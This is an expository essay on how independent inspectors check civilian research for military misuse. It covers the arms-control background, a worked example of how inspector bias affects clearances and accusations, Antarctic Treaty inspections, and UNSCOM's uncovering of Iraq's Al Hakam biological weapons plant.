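# Independent Inspection of Civilian Research for Military Misuse, from Weapons Inspectors to Audits of AI Training Runs

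## What inspectors must establish, and how interest distorts their reports

In an independent inspection of civilian research, an outside group called an inspection body enters a laboratory, factory or computing centre that its owner has declared civilian. The group checks for military misuse, which is military work that a treaty, a law or a condition of funding forbids. Its report may be a clearance, meaning that it found no violation, or an adverse finding, meaning that it concluded a violation occurred or probably occurred.

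Most of the experience comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects reactors and nuclear plants to check that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged those states to accept such checks since 1970. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set up a broadly similar system for the chemical industry. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, set up no such system because its members disagreed about how well inspection of biology would work, according to John Carlson of Australia's safeguards office (Carlson (2006), in *Experience and Challenges in WMD Treaty Verification*). Outside organisations now also test AI models, and researchers have proposed checks on the large computations that produce them.

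Specialists call the whole process verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. The judgement is useful only if people believe it, and they are hard to convince when the inspector has an interested affiliation, meaning a tie of employment, funding, nationality, ownership or collaboration that gives the inspector a stake in the result. Such ties are common because the people who know enough to inspect a field have usually worked in it.

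### Presence and purpose

Weapons inspectors can often settle a case by counting. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. UNIDIR notes that they chose a total ban partly because zero missiles are easier to verify than a small permitted number. Under a total ban any missile is a violation, so inspectors don't need to establish what its owner meant to do with it.

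Inspectors rarely find such an object in research, because its materials and tools are dual use, serving both civilian and military ends. A vaccine developer and a weapons maker may need the same bacterium and fermenter, and either an office or an army can use a general-purpose AI model.

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, considered how inspectors might police a ban on large missiles in the United States. Guidance computers were hard to police because they did much the same work as computers in offices and laboratories, and most well-equipped radio shops stocked the parts for both. An inventory of a shop therefore could not show which parts would end up in a missile. Gyroscopes were easier to police because a long-range missile needs them machined so precisely that only a limited number of factories could build the machine tools, and inspectors could watch those factories.

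Nuclear material is like the gyroscope. Carlson explains that power reactors typically run on uranium with 3 to 4% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons typically take 80% or more, so measuring the uranium-235 content gives strong evidence of the material's purpose. Chlorine is more like the computer part. It can be used as a chemical weapon, but it is so common in industry that the routine inspections leave it out.

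When finding a substance or piece of equipment doesn't settle what it is for, inspectors have to infer its purpose from circumstances, such as whether a laboratory makes more of a substance than its stated project needs, who funds it, and which records are missing. To do this, they need to know what ordinary civilian work looks like. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued in a journal issue from UNIDIR (1999) that this is one benefit of sending people rather than instruments alone, because a trained inspector on site learns what is normal and notices departures from it. He also acknowledged that an inspection can confirm that nothing irregular appears to be going on at one place at one time, but cannot predict what a state will do later. Rich Hooper, a former IAEA manager writing in the same issue, compared the nuclear inspector to a financial auditor, whose assurance covers the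 correctness of the accounts a client presents but not what the client left out.

### Two errors and three audiences

An inspection body can make two kinds of error. It may clear a site where a violation is under way (a false clearance) or report a violation where there is none (a false alarm).

A false clearance gives the violator cover. UNIDIR warns of states that use inspection to claim a "clean bill of health", and Iraq for a time passed off a biological weapons plant as a maker of animal feed. Routine nuclear inspections also missed secret programmes, some of them part of a pattern of concealment lasting up to 20 years. Carlson attributes these failures partly to a lack of detection techniques and partly to how the inspectors worked. They could enter only agreed points within a site, and in a "checklist" culture they had learned to look no further than the obvious.

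False alarms can halt useful research, make the next accusation harder to believe and, between hostile states, supply a pretext for sanctions or war. If inspectors require more suspicion before they accuse, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more misuse. They need better evidence to reduce both errors, and evidence about purpose tends to be poor.

Neither error has to fall to zero. Melman held that inspection works if it makes evasion extremely difficult, and UNIDIR's proposed test is whether inspection has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation in time to act. Melman could estimate how large a significant violation would be for missiles. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles would devastate one of the larger countries, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of labour, which is difficult to hide. Such estimates are seldom possible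 for research, because a small team with ordinary equipment could produce a dangerous organism.

Even a correct report can fail, because three audiences have to believe it and each has different doubts. The inspected party fears spying and prejudice, and it will not let inspectors see much unless it trusts them to some degree. It can also benefit from being inspected, since UNIDIR observes that chemical companies can advertise a successful inspection. The accuser worries that the inspectors cleared the party because they were friendly or naive. Third parties, such as other governments, funders and the public, often decide what happens next, and many of them cannot assess the technical evidence, so they judge the inspectors instead. Robert Kelley, who took part in nuclear inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, draws the lessons that the world may not universally accept even a successful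 disarmament, and that credibility depends on the inspectors' integrity (Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*).

### Independence, impartiality and competence

Integrity includes independence, impartiality and competence, and an inspector can have some of these without the others. Inspectors are independent if nobody with a stake in the result can reward, punish or dismiss them for it. They are impartial if they would interpret the same evidence in the same way whichever side it helped. They are competent if they can find the evidence and recognise it. Outsiders can check inspectors' independence from their contracts and nationality, and can partly judge their competence from their careers. Impartiality is harder to observe, so people tend to infer it from independence.

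An inspector's ties are an unreliable guide to whether her report is honest. A government scientist may report exactly what she saw, and an inspector with no tie to either side may still want a particular outcome. Kydd (2003) made the second point about mediators in *Which Side Are You On?*, using a mathematical model of bargaining. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight, true or not, so neither side should believe her. A mediator who shares one side's preferences can persuade that side to give way, because she would have told it if the opponent were bluffing.

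Kydd's examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American Secretary of State Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, sent word to Argentina's ruler that the British would fight. This was true, but the ruler did not believe it. In 1999 Russia, which leaned towards Serbia, persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously. Kydd acknowledges a rival reading, in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic by then and the invasion threat mattered little. Inspectors who want above all to avert a war, or to keep their access, are in a similar position to the peace-loving mediator, and would have an incentive to issue a clearance whatever they found.

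Competence also conflicts with independence in a more practical way, because knowledge of nuclear weapons design is mostly confined to the states that have them. When Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme in 2003, it turned out to hold drawings for a nuclear explosive device. The IAEA had its own experts on uranium enrichment but, Kelley reports, largely lacked expertise in weapons. Member states therefore agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two nuclear-armed states, would examine the designs. Nobody else was well placed to read them, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty is intended to keep such knowledge from spreading. Yet the inspections were also meant to look international, and not like the work of one or two governments hostile to Libya. Expertise can also make inspectors less impartial, because someone who has spent a career looking for weapons may be quick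 to see them.

### A worked example

How much an interest damages a report depends on which way the interest points and what the report concludes. Suppose that 20% of sites of some kind break the rule. An honest inspector detects 70% of violations and raises a false alarm at 5% of innocent sites. Of 1,000 sites, 200 are in violation and 800 are innocent. The inspector accuses 140 of the violators and misses 60. She also accuses 40 of the innocent sites and clears the other 760. The chance that a site is in violation, given her report, is then:

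- after a clearance, 60 / (60 + 760) = 7.3%
- after an adverse finding, 140 / (140 + 40) = 77.8%

Now suppose a friendly inspector does the same work but reports half of all adverse findings as clearances. That leaves 70 of the 140 true findings and 20 of the 40 false alarms, so the probability that a site with an adverse finding is a violator is still 70 / (70 + 20) = 77.8%. The cleared sites now consist of 780 innocent sites, the 60 violators the inspector missed and the 70 whose findings were changed to clearances. The probability that a cleared site is a violator is therefore 130 / 910 = 14.3%, about twice what it was before.

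A hostile inspector instead turns a fifth of clearances into accusations. That moves 12 of the 60 missed violators and 152 of the 760 cleared innocents into the accused group. Only 152 / (152 + 192) = 44.2% of the accused are now violators, while the share of violators among the cleared is still 48 / (48 + 608) = 7.3%.

| Inspector | Violators among cleared sites | Chance of violation after a clearance | Violators among accused sites | Chance of violation after an adverse finding |
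|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 of 820 | 7.3% | 140 of 180 | 77.8% |
| Friendly | 130 of 910 | 14.3% | 70 of 90 | 77.8% |
| Hostile | 48 of 656 | 7.3% | 152 of 344 | 44.2% |

A report against the inspector's interest loses none of its value as evidence. A friendly inspector suppresses true and false accusations in equal proportion, so the ratio of true to false among the remaining accusations is unchanged. A hostile inspector does the same to clearances.

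This assumes that an inspector's chance of burying or inventing a finding does not depend on the truth. Real inspectors may not behave this way. A friend of the inspected party has most reason to bury the findings that are correct and serious. If she buried 90% of the true findings and only 10% of the false alarms, 14 true findings and 36 false alarms would remain, so an adverse finding from her would have a 28% chance of being correct.

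The audience must also know which way the inspector is biased. If it thinks she is equally likely to be the friendly inspector or the hostile one, it has to average over both, and the probability of misuse is then 51.2% after an adverse finding and 11.4% after a clearance. Both reports are less informative than the honest inspector's, whereas a bias in a known direction damages only one kind of report.

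The same arithmetic applies to an inspector with no ties and little expertise, who detects 30% of violations with the same 5% rate of false alarms. The probability of a violation is 140 / 900 = 15.6% after she gives a clearance and 60 / 100 = 60% after she reports an adverse finding. The friendly expert does better on both counts, even though she suppresses half of what she finds. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader's choice between an adviser who shares the leader's politics but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. They find that as the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, then at higher levels of bias drop the informed one instead.

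### When a biased source is the better one

The idea that biased advice can be useful goes back to the political scientist Randall Calvert. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) showed that under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker relying on imperfect advice should seek out sources that lean her own way. This result does not depend on biased advice being easier to get or valued for its own sake. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied this idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

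Myers's claim is stronger than the example above supports, because there the friendly inspector's accusation was exactly as likely to be right as the honest inspector's. Her accusation becomes more reliable if she accuses her friends only when the evidence is strong. Suppose strong evidence supports 80 of the 140 true findings and 5 of the 40 false alarms, and she publishes only those. Her accusations are then right 80 times in 85, or 94.1%. A government that requires 90% certainty before imposing sanctions would act on her accusation but not on the honest inspector's. The honest inspector could close the gap by reporting how strong her evidence was, so the friendly inspector has this advantage only where inspectors report just a verdict.

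Calvert himself concluded that people may do well to consult their own side. The easiest illustration is a set-up from the working paper *Audi Alteram Partem*, which reports an experiment with two sources of opposite bias. Each source tells the truth when it knows it and otherwise gives its favourite answer. Suppose each knows the truth about half of the guilty sites and half of the innocent ones among the 1,000. The friendly source accuses 100 sites, all guilty, and clears 900, of which 100 are guilty (11.1%). The hostile source clears 400 sites, all innocent, and accuses 600, of which 200 are guilty (33.3%).

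A bystander who would act only if a violation were more likely than not cannot use the hostile source, because even the sites it accuses have less than a 50% chance of a violation. The friendly source gives her 100 cases to act on. An accuser who would act on a 10% chance has no use for the friendly source, because even the sites it clears have an 11.1% chance of a violation, but the hostile source identifies 400 sites that he can leave alone. According to *Audi Alteram Partem*, a like-minded source is preferable unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable. The audiences of an inspection may therefore reasonably want different inspectors, and a mixed team may serve them better than a neutral one, provided that its members can publish their disagreements.

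### Six questions about an inspection body

The example assumed rates at which inspectors detect misuse, bury findings and invent them. In practice institutions determine these rates, and these questions help to estimate them: who appoints the inspectors, who pays them, who can refuse or remove them, who chooses what they inspect, what access they get, and who controls the report.

Inspectors' bias depends mostly on who appoints them, who pays them and who can remove them. Treaties commonly restrict inspection to people who have been designated, or formally approved, and ElBaradei notes in UNIDIR that the inspected party has a role in approving them. A state that can refuse individuals can keep out the most capable inspectors as well as hostile ones. The influence of money is less visible. International inspectorates depend on their member states for funds and technical support, and some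 of their staff are on secondment, still employed and paid by a government or company. The power to remove inspectors can influence them even if nobody uses it, because they know it exists.

The choice of sites and the extent of access determine how much even an honest inspector can detect. In the 1990s the IAEA set its inspection effort by a formula based on the size and complexity of each state's nuclear industry. Carlson reports that about 60% of the effort went to Canada, Germany and Japan, although the known violations were elsewhere. Access can also be limited for legitimate reasons. Under managed access, the host may shroud equipment or switch off computers irrelevant to the inspection, so that inspectors can answer their question without learning unrelated secrets. However, these restrictions could also hide a violation. If they cut the detection rate in the worked example from 70%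 to 20%, the chance of a violation after an honest clearance is 17.4%, only slightly below the initial 20%.

Even when inspectors do their work properly, whoever controls their report can suppress a finding. The IAEA, at its members' wish, keeps confidential the information that states give it for verification. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, gives every party access to data from its monitoring stations, which are already working although the treaty is not yet in force. Any government can therefore analyze a suspicious tremor itself, which makes a detection much harder to suppress.

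## Antarctic research stations, inspected by rival states

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, covers everything south of 60 degrees south. It goes further than the test-ban treaty in letting governments check for themselves, because its leading members can send their own officials to inspect stations. The signatories set up no inspectorate and did not seek neutral inspectors. American officials, working openly for a rival government, may inspect a Chinese station.

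### The rules

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", such as military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. States may still bring soldiers and military equipment for research or another peaceful purpose, because polar expeditions relied heavily on military transport. An inspector who meets an air force crew at a station must therefore establish what the crew is there to do before she can call its presence a violation.

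Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* gives the right of inspection to the consultative parties, the states that do substantial research in Antarctica and share in decisions about it. There were 29 in 2023. Each may designate observers, who must be its own nationals. Observers may enter any station at any time and examine all its equipment, and they may board ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. The inspecting state must give the other parties its observers' names but, unlike the agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants, it doesn't need anyone's consent to its choices. The treaty also permits observation from the air and requires each party to announce in advance its expeditions, stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

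The inspecting state appoints and pays the inspectors, chooses the stations and writes the report. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes this arrangement to American negotiators, who insisted on the right to inspect alone because they remembered the trouble of inspecting with other countries during the Korean War. Its author, William Muntean, is a former State Department official who led an American inspection in 2020.

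Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, made a more general case for inspection by opponents. He argued that hostile states can arrange to inspect each other's facilities more easily than they can set up an international inspection body, because they don't have to agree on a common staff. He saw no reason to think inspection by opponents would be less effective.

The Americans also wanted a precedent for on-site inspection, because the Soviet Union was refusing it in other arms talks. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) credits the treaty with preparing the way for the inspections in the 1987 missile treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both superpowers probably found it easier to concede open access in Antarctica than at home, where they had military secrets to protect.

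In 1991, the parties adopted an environmental protocol. Its Article 14, reproduced by the Biodiversity Center of Japan, lets them use the treaty's regular meeting to designate observers collectively. These observers would check compliance with the protocol, but not with the military ban.

### An inspection in 2020

Australia inspected six stations between 5 January and 2 February 2020. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* describes the trip almost day by day. Two stations belonged to China and one each to South Korea, Germany, Russia and Belarus. Four of the six had never been inspected before, and Russia's Molodezhnaya had not been inspected on the ground since 1983.

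The treaty's secretariat circulated the observers' names to all parties on 20 December 2019, about two weeks before the first visit. An American team, which inspected three stations on the Ross Sea that season, also announced its members in December but kept its destinations secret. It told the stations it was coming about 36 hours before it reached the first one. Muntean calls this notice a customary courtesy, meant to avoid disrupting research and to reduce the risk of a transport emergency.

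The Australian team had four members: the director of the Antarctic Division, a policy adviser and a field leader from the Division, and a lawyer from the foreign ministry. The Americans sent national security experts from the State Department and the Coast Guard, and specialists in polar operations and the environment from two science agencies.

The Australian inspectors relied on other countries for transport and lodging. They flew to Antarctica on an American aircraft, and Italy lent them beds and helicopters. At Molodezhnaya, the Russians housed the team inspecting them, and bad weather extended the stay to more than a week.

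The team spent the morning of 5 January at South Korea's Jang Bogo station and the afternoon at China's site on Inexpressible Island. At Jang Bogo the station leader gave a presentation and then accompanied the inspectors through the control room, laboratories, medical suite, generators, warehouses and fuel stores. The inspectors worked partly from advisory checklists agreed by the treaty parties, and compared the station with South Korea's own environmental assessment of it.

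The inspectors reported that all six stations complied with the treaty, including the ban on military measures. Most of the detail concerns operations and the environment. They admired the batteries and wastewater plans at Taishan, a Chinese camp far inland, and worried about decaying buildings and hazardous stores at Molodezhnaya.

The environmental protocol also requires the inspecting state to send its report to the governments concerned, which can comment on the findings but cannot remove them. The report and comments then go to all parties, which consider them at the next treaty meeting before both become public.

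The American team also visited the Inexpressible Island site and found no violation. It saw no weapons, military equipment or explosives at the three stations it inspected, which were Chinese, Italian and South Korean. It urged China to submit the final environmental evaluation for its new station, which China did in October 2021.

The two reports seem to disagree about whether Jang Bogo used military personnel. The Australian report states that it used none, based on what station personnel told the team. CSIS reports that the American inspectors found some there. Staff may have changed between the visits, or the two sides may have counted different people as military. Neither case would be a violation, but an inspector who relies on her hosts for such facts cannot give much assurance about them.

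### Sixty years of inspections

Muntean cites treaty secretariat records that list 60 inspections from 1961 to early 2024, the latest in February 2020. Australia's inspection of French stations in December 2023 and an American inspection in January 2026 bring the total to at least 62. *The utility of inspections* reports a higher total, 386 since 1962 by 23 of the 29 consultative parties, apparently because it counts each site separately.

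The United States has carried out the most inspections, 17 by Muntean's count in 2024, though he later called the one in January 2026 the sixteenth. Britain has carried out only eight but visited 138 sites, more than any other country. China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015. Russia took part in two joint inspections with the United States in 2012, and the U.S. Department of State announced that the joint team would check compliance with the ban on military measures as well as with environmental duties. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the treaty's first three decades, and 22 did in the next three.

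States tend to inspect the areas they know. Argentina and Chile have each made six inspections, all inside the territory they claim, and Britain has inspected outside its own claim only twice. Elsewhere, the gaps between inspections are long. According to the Australian Antarctic Division, France's Dumont d'Urville station went without an inspection from 1995 to 2023, and Press and McGee note that some facilities have never had one. The 386 site visits since 1962 average six or seven a year. At that rate, visiting each of today's 114 stations once would take around 17 years.

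Neither team reported a military violation in 2020, and Muntean's history of the inspections mentions no earlier team that did.

### What a rival's report is worth

That record would be weak evidence if allies had done all the inspections. New Zealand, an American ally, carried out the first one in 1963, at two American stations. In the earlier worked example, a violation was about twice as likely after a friendly inspector's clearance as after a hostile one's. The American inspections of two Soviet stations in 1964 and of China's site in 2020 were therefore better tests. The United States cleared the sites both times, though it would have gained from exposing a violation.

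A rival's accusation is much weaker evidence. In the example, the hostile inspector was right about only 152 of the 344 sites she accused. But the Antarctic Treaty allows any other consultative party to inspect the same sites. Suppose the example's honest inspector, now from a third state, visits all 344, and her errors are independent of the first inspector's. She accuses about 106 of the violators and 10 of the innocent sites, so a site that both inspectors accuse is in violation about 92% of the time. Of the sites she clears, 20% are in violation, the same share as before anyone inspected. A single accusation from a rival is therefore best treated as a reason for another state to inspect.

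This reasoning assumes that a rival wants to find violations, which is only partly true in Antarctica. Before the 1964 inspection, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American team to always remember that the other states there had been friendly and that American policy was to keep it that way. Neighbouring stations also depend on each other in emergencies. The main concern in the 2020 American report was that accidents at Chinese, Italian or South Korean stations might draw resources away from the American base at McMurdo.

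National inspectors have another reason to be polite, since their governments usually have stations that other countries may inspect next. If outsiders cannot tell whether rivalry or courtesy influences a team more, they should trust its clearance of a station somewhat less than a declared enemy's.

### Cost, courtesy and missing reports

The right to inspect is formally equal, but few states can easily afford to use it, especially away from the Antarctic Peninsula. *Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, an official checklist with an introductory note, attributes the growing interest in joint inspections to a wish to share transport costs. Press and McGee recommend more inspection from the air, which would help countries without large fleets. Inspectors could see a new runway or radar dome from an aircraft but would learn little about what a laboratory does.

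A related complaint is that inspection has drifted away from its military purpose. *The utility of inspections* describes a shift from demilitarisation in the early years to environmental checks after the 1991 protocol. The Australian report fits this description, as it covers waste and fuel much more than military use. But environmental inspectors still get inside the stations, and a team checking generators and warehouses for pollution would also notice a weapons store. On the American inspection in 2020, every team member could collect information on any of the subjects the team covered.

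With 36 hours' notice, a station's staff could not hide a missile site, but they could switch off a receiver or remove a hard drive. Press and McGee say most inspected facilities get some warning, for the inspectors' safety.

Inspectors are also supposed to arrive with a list of what the host has declared, but that list is often missing. Only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 treaty meeting, according to CSIS. China filed none from 2017 to 2022, when it began work on its station on Inexpressible Island. Almost no country reports on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. In May 2026 the parties adopted a resolution urging each other to improve their reporting, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted the meeting.

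### Antennas and the disputes over Chinese and Russian stations

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, which a visitor can recognise. Most suspicions today concern electronics with both civilian and military uses. Satellites in polar orbit pass near the poles on every circuit, so a ground station in Antarctica can contact them often. The same dish may collect weather data for scientists and serve a military satellite, and an inspector cannot see where the data go after they leave the continent.

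Neither 2020 team, as described, included a specialist in satellites or signals. Better-qualified inspectors could judge which frequencies and orbits an antenna suits, but they would still need to know who uses it. They would also need a legal test, since Article I does not specify how much military use turns a research antenna into a military measure. A strict test could be awkward for the inspecting states too, since Muntean recommends examining the satellite navigation equipment of every operator in Antarctica, including that of the American Global Positioning System.

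Press, a former director of the Australian Antarctic Division, and McGee acknowledge the criticism that inspectors cannot detect dual-use technology but decline to debate it. They defend inspection as a way for states to assure each other that the core rules are being followed. That defence works for military bases and weapons, but inspectors can detect so little about how an antenna is used that clearing it barely changes the likelihood that it has a military use.

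This uncertainty leaves room for very different opinions. Michał Bogusz of Poland's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) writes in *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) that Chinese research facilities play an important role in the rivalry with the United States in space. Alexander Gray, a former White House security official, went further. He told Newsweek that the American administration believes China is militarising some bases and keeps undeclared soldiers there, and probably intelligence officers. He offered no evidence, according to China Decoded's *Pole to Pole*, a Newsweek newsletter. Undeclared soldiers would not set China apart from other countries, since few of them file the military part of their reports.

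Alan Hemmings, an expert on Antarctic governance, told the South African newspaper Daily Maverick that there is only "weak" evidence of Chinese or Russian military intelligence gathering, and that nearly all the allegations come from right-wing think tanks. He is more critical of Russia's seismic surveys for oil and gas, which he believes break the 1991 protocol's mining ban but not the treaty.

In January 2026, American officials inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, East Antarctica, unannounced. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) presents the inspection as a way to answer questions about possible security threats. The treaty parties, including China and Russia, welcomed the American report at their meeting in May.

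China's station on Inexpressible Island, now called Qinling, has expanded since inspectors cleared it in 2020. The Australian team that year saw a temporary facility with several systems still to be installed. China opened the permanent station in February 2024, and Xinhua's *China kicks off 43rd Antarctic scientific expedition* (2026) reports that the expedition that left in November will complete its main building and communications systems, which the 2020 inspections could not have covered.

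## United Nations inspectors in Iraq and their ties to governments

The inspectors who searched Iraq for forbidden weapons in the 1990s acted for the United Nations, unlike Antarctic inspectors, who work openly for the governments that send them. But national governments still employed and paid most of the inspectors in Iraq, and supplied people who knew how chemical and biological weapons are made. The United States also used the inspections to gather its own intelligence, and the inspection body was shut down after this became public.

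The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find these and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. Iraq badly wanted to be cleared because it hoped this would end the sanctions on its economy.

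### Experts on loan

UNSCOM started with broad powers and no approved budget. UNMOVIC, which later replaced it, reports in its review *Observations and Lessons Learned* that UNSCOM relied on donations from member states and on Iraqi assets frozen in the United States. Almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors were on secondment. The United States lent a U-2 reconnaissance plane painted in UN colours, supporting governments gave six helicopters with their crews, and New Zealand supplied communications staff. Many people expected the job to take about a year, so there seemed little need for a permanent organisation.

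Secondment was fast, and the first team reached Iraq within two months. It also brought in rare skills, since the few people who have produced chemical or biological agents in bulk and loaded them into weapons come from very few states. Many governments sent their best experts at first but later tended to offer less experienced people. UNSCOM also could not always get the same inspector back for a follow-up visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning what their predecessors had known.

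Weapons experts also had to learn how to inspect. Chief inspectors had three days of training before a mission, and the others learned on the job. Sellström recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that he became a chief inspector after years of research on the medical effects of chemical weapons, with only a superficial understanding of biological weapons and no training in inspection.

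The inspectors still achieved a great deal. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, credits UNSCOM with destroying or accounting for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. UNSCOM also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. Iraq had declared many of these weapons itself, but it declared no biological weapons, so the inspectors had to find out whether it had made any.

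### Al Hakam

Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in 1988, in the desert about an hour's drive from Baghdad. According to a United Nations (2005) summary of the weapons programme, the coalition had not identified the plant and so did not bomb it in 1991. After the war Iraq declared it a civilian site. Officials told inspectors that it made a protein supplement for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops, according to the Middle East Policy Council.

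Al Hakam looked odd for a feed factory. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*, which draws on interviews with former inspectors, describes guard towers, a high barbed-wire fence, unusually wide gaps between the buildings and three scrawny chickens. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, thought the fermenters were far too small, since protein makers dismiss anything under 100,000 litres. The monthly production records that Iraq supplied did not make sense. All the biologists from Salman Pak, a known biological weapons site, now worked there.

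None of this evidence was conclusive. A country under sanctions might well make animal feed with small second-hand fermenters and employ whatever biologists it had. Iraq also did substantial work on the civilian projects. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* records that builders laid foundations for a protein plant with a 50,000-litre fermenter, and that officials went abroad in June 1995 to discuss buying a complete factory. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that the insecticide work was a cover for keeping the equipment and skills together.

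The inspectors disagreed, largely along national lines. French and Russian inspectors argued that a weapons plant would need elaborate ventilation to protect its workers from leaks, and Al Hakam had none. American and British inspectors suspected that Iraq wanted them to draw that conclusion. Jonathan Tucker, who visited with a UN team in February 1995, believes that Iraq deliberately put its workers at risk to avoid revealing the plant's purpose.

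The ventilation argument also appealed to people who were not Russian, so Russia's defense of Iraq at the United Nations may not fully explain the split. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) relays an account by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, of an internal report from April 1994. A team under a German chief inspector concluded that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, and that UNSCOM already knew all there was to know about Iraqi biology. The report infuriated some of the team's members. If Trevan is right, UNSCOM came close to a false clearance because some of its experts assumed that Iraq would follow normal safety practice.

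The evidence that disproved the cover story came largely from outside the plant. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, asked governments for their records of dual-use exports to Iraq. These showed that Iraq had bought 42 tonnes of growth media, nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Inspectors could find only 22 tonnes, and Iraq claimed that hospitals had used the other 20 in diagnostic tests. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the UNSCOM inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, explains that the types and amounts were wrong for hospitals and pointed to industrial-scale production.

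The export records also listed a high-power ventilator, which the French and Russian inspectors had said a weapons plant would need. Inspectors followed project code names through a series of interviews and established that Iraq had bought it for Al Hakam but never installed it. The French and Russian inspectors were right that the designers of a weapons plant would want such a ventilator, but wrong to treat its absence as proof that Al Hakam was innocent.

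A sample from the insecticide line added to the suspicion, because an electron microscope showed that the bacteria lacked the toxin crystals that kill insects. The particles were also so light that they would drift far downwind, whereas a farmer wants insecticide to settle on his own field. Inspectors concluded that Iraq was using the line to practise making a better anthrax weapon.

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM drew up a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it can account for. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the Iraq war, UNSCOM concluded that Al Hakam was a dedicated biological weapons plant and confronted Iraq in February 1995. Iraq responded with a declaration in March, admitting only to defensive research by ten people.

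The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes how Iraq admitted to its biological weapons programme in stages. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam for offensive purposes, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein and a former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It said Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. UNSCOM could not confirm these figures. It oversaw the plant's demolition in 1996.

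Kamel's defection therefore prompted the admission about filled weapons, but the inspectors had already forced Iraq to concede what Al Hakam was for. Their seconded experts knew what to look for and which explanations were absurd. Some people accepted UNSCOM's conclusion only after Iraq confessed. Victor Mizin, an UNSCOM inspector in 1994 and 1995, told The Christian Science Monitor that Russia had vigorously insisted that Iraq had no biological weapons, and that Iraq's admission made Russia look stupid.

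The inspectors also learned from the case to distrust gaps in Iraq's accounts. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons and documents, which made a full accounting impossible. It then used this destruction to hide other things. For example, it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to conceal that it was making its own missile engines. UNMOVIC acknowledges that after 1995 the burden fell increasingly on Iraq to prove that it had nothing left.

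### American use of the inspections

Iraq had long complained that UNSCOM cared more about collecting intelligence than about disarmament. The United States did want more than disarmament, though the complaint was easy to dismiss while Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme. The Iraq Inquiry quotes the memoir of Richard Haass, a former American official, on the CIA's part in a covert attempt to oust Saddam Hussein. Iraq crushed the coup in March 1995, a month after UNSCOM had confronted it about Al Hakam.

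From late 1996 UNSCOM investigated how Iraq hid its weapons, which brought it close to the security services that protected Saddam. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left on 16 December, immediately before American and British air strikes. On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe, citing sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's investigation to learn about those services. The information had reportedly helped the United States choose targets for the December strikes.

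The Clinton administration confirmed part of this, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, the administration had provided reconnaissance photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. The Washington Post reported that American officials gave the relevant intercepts to UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest.

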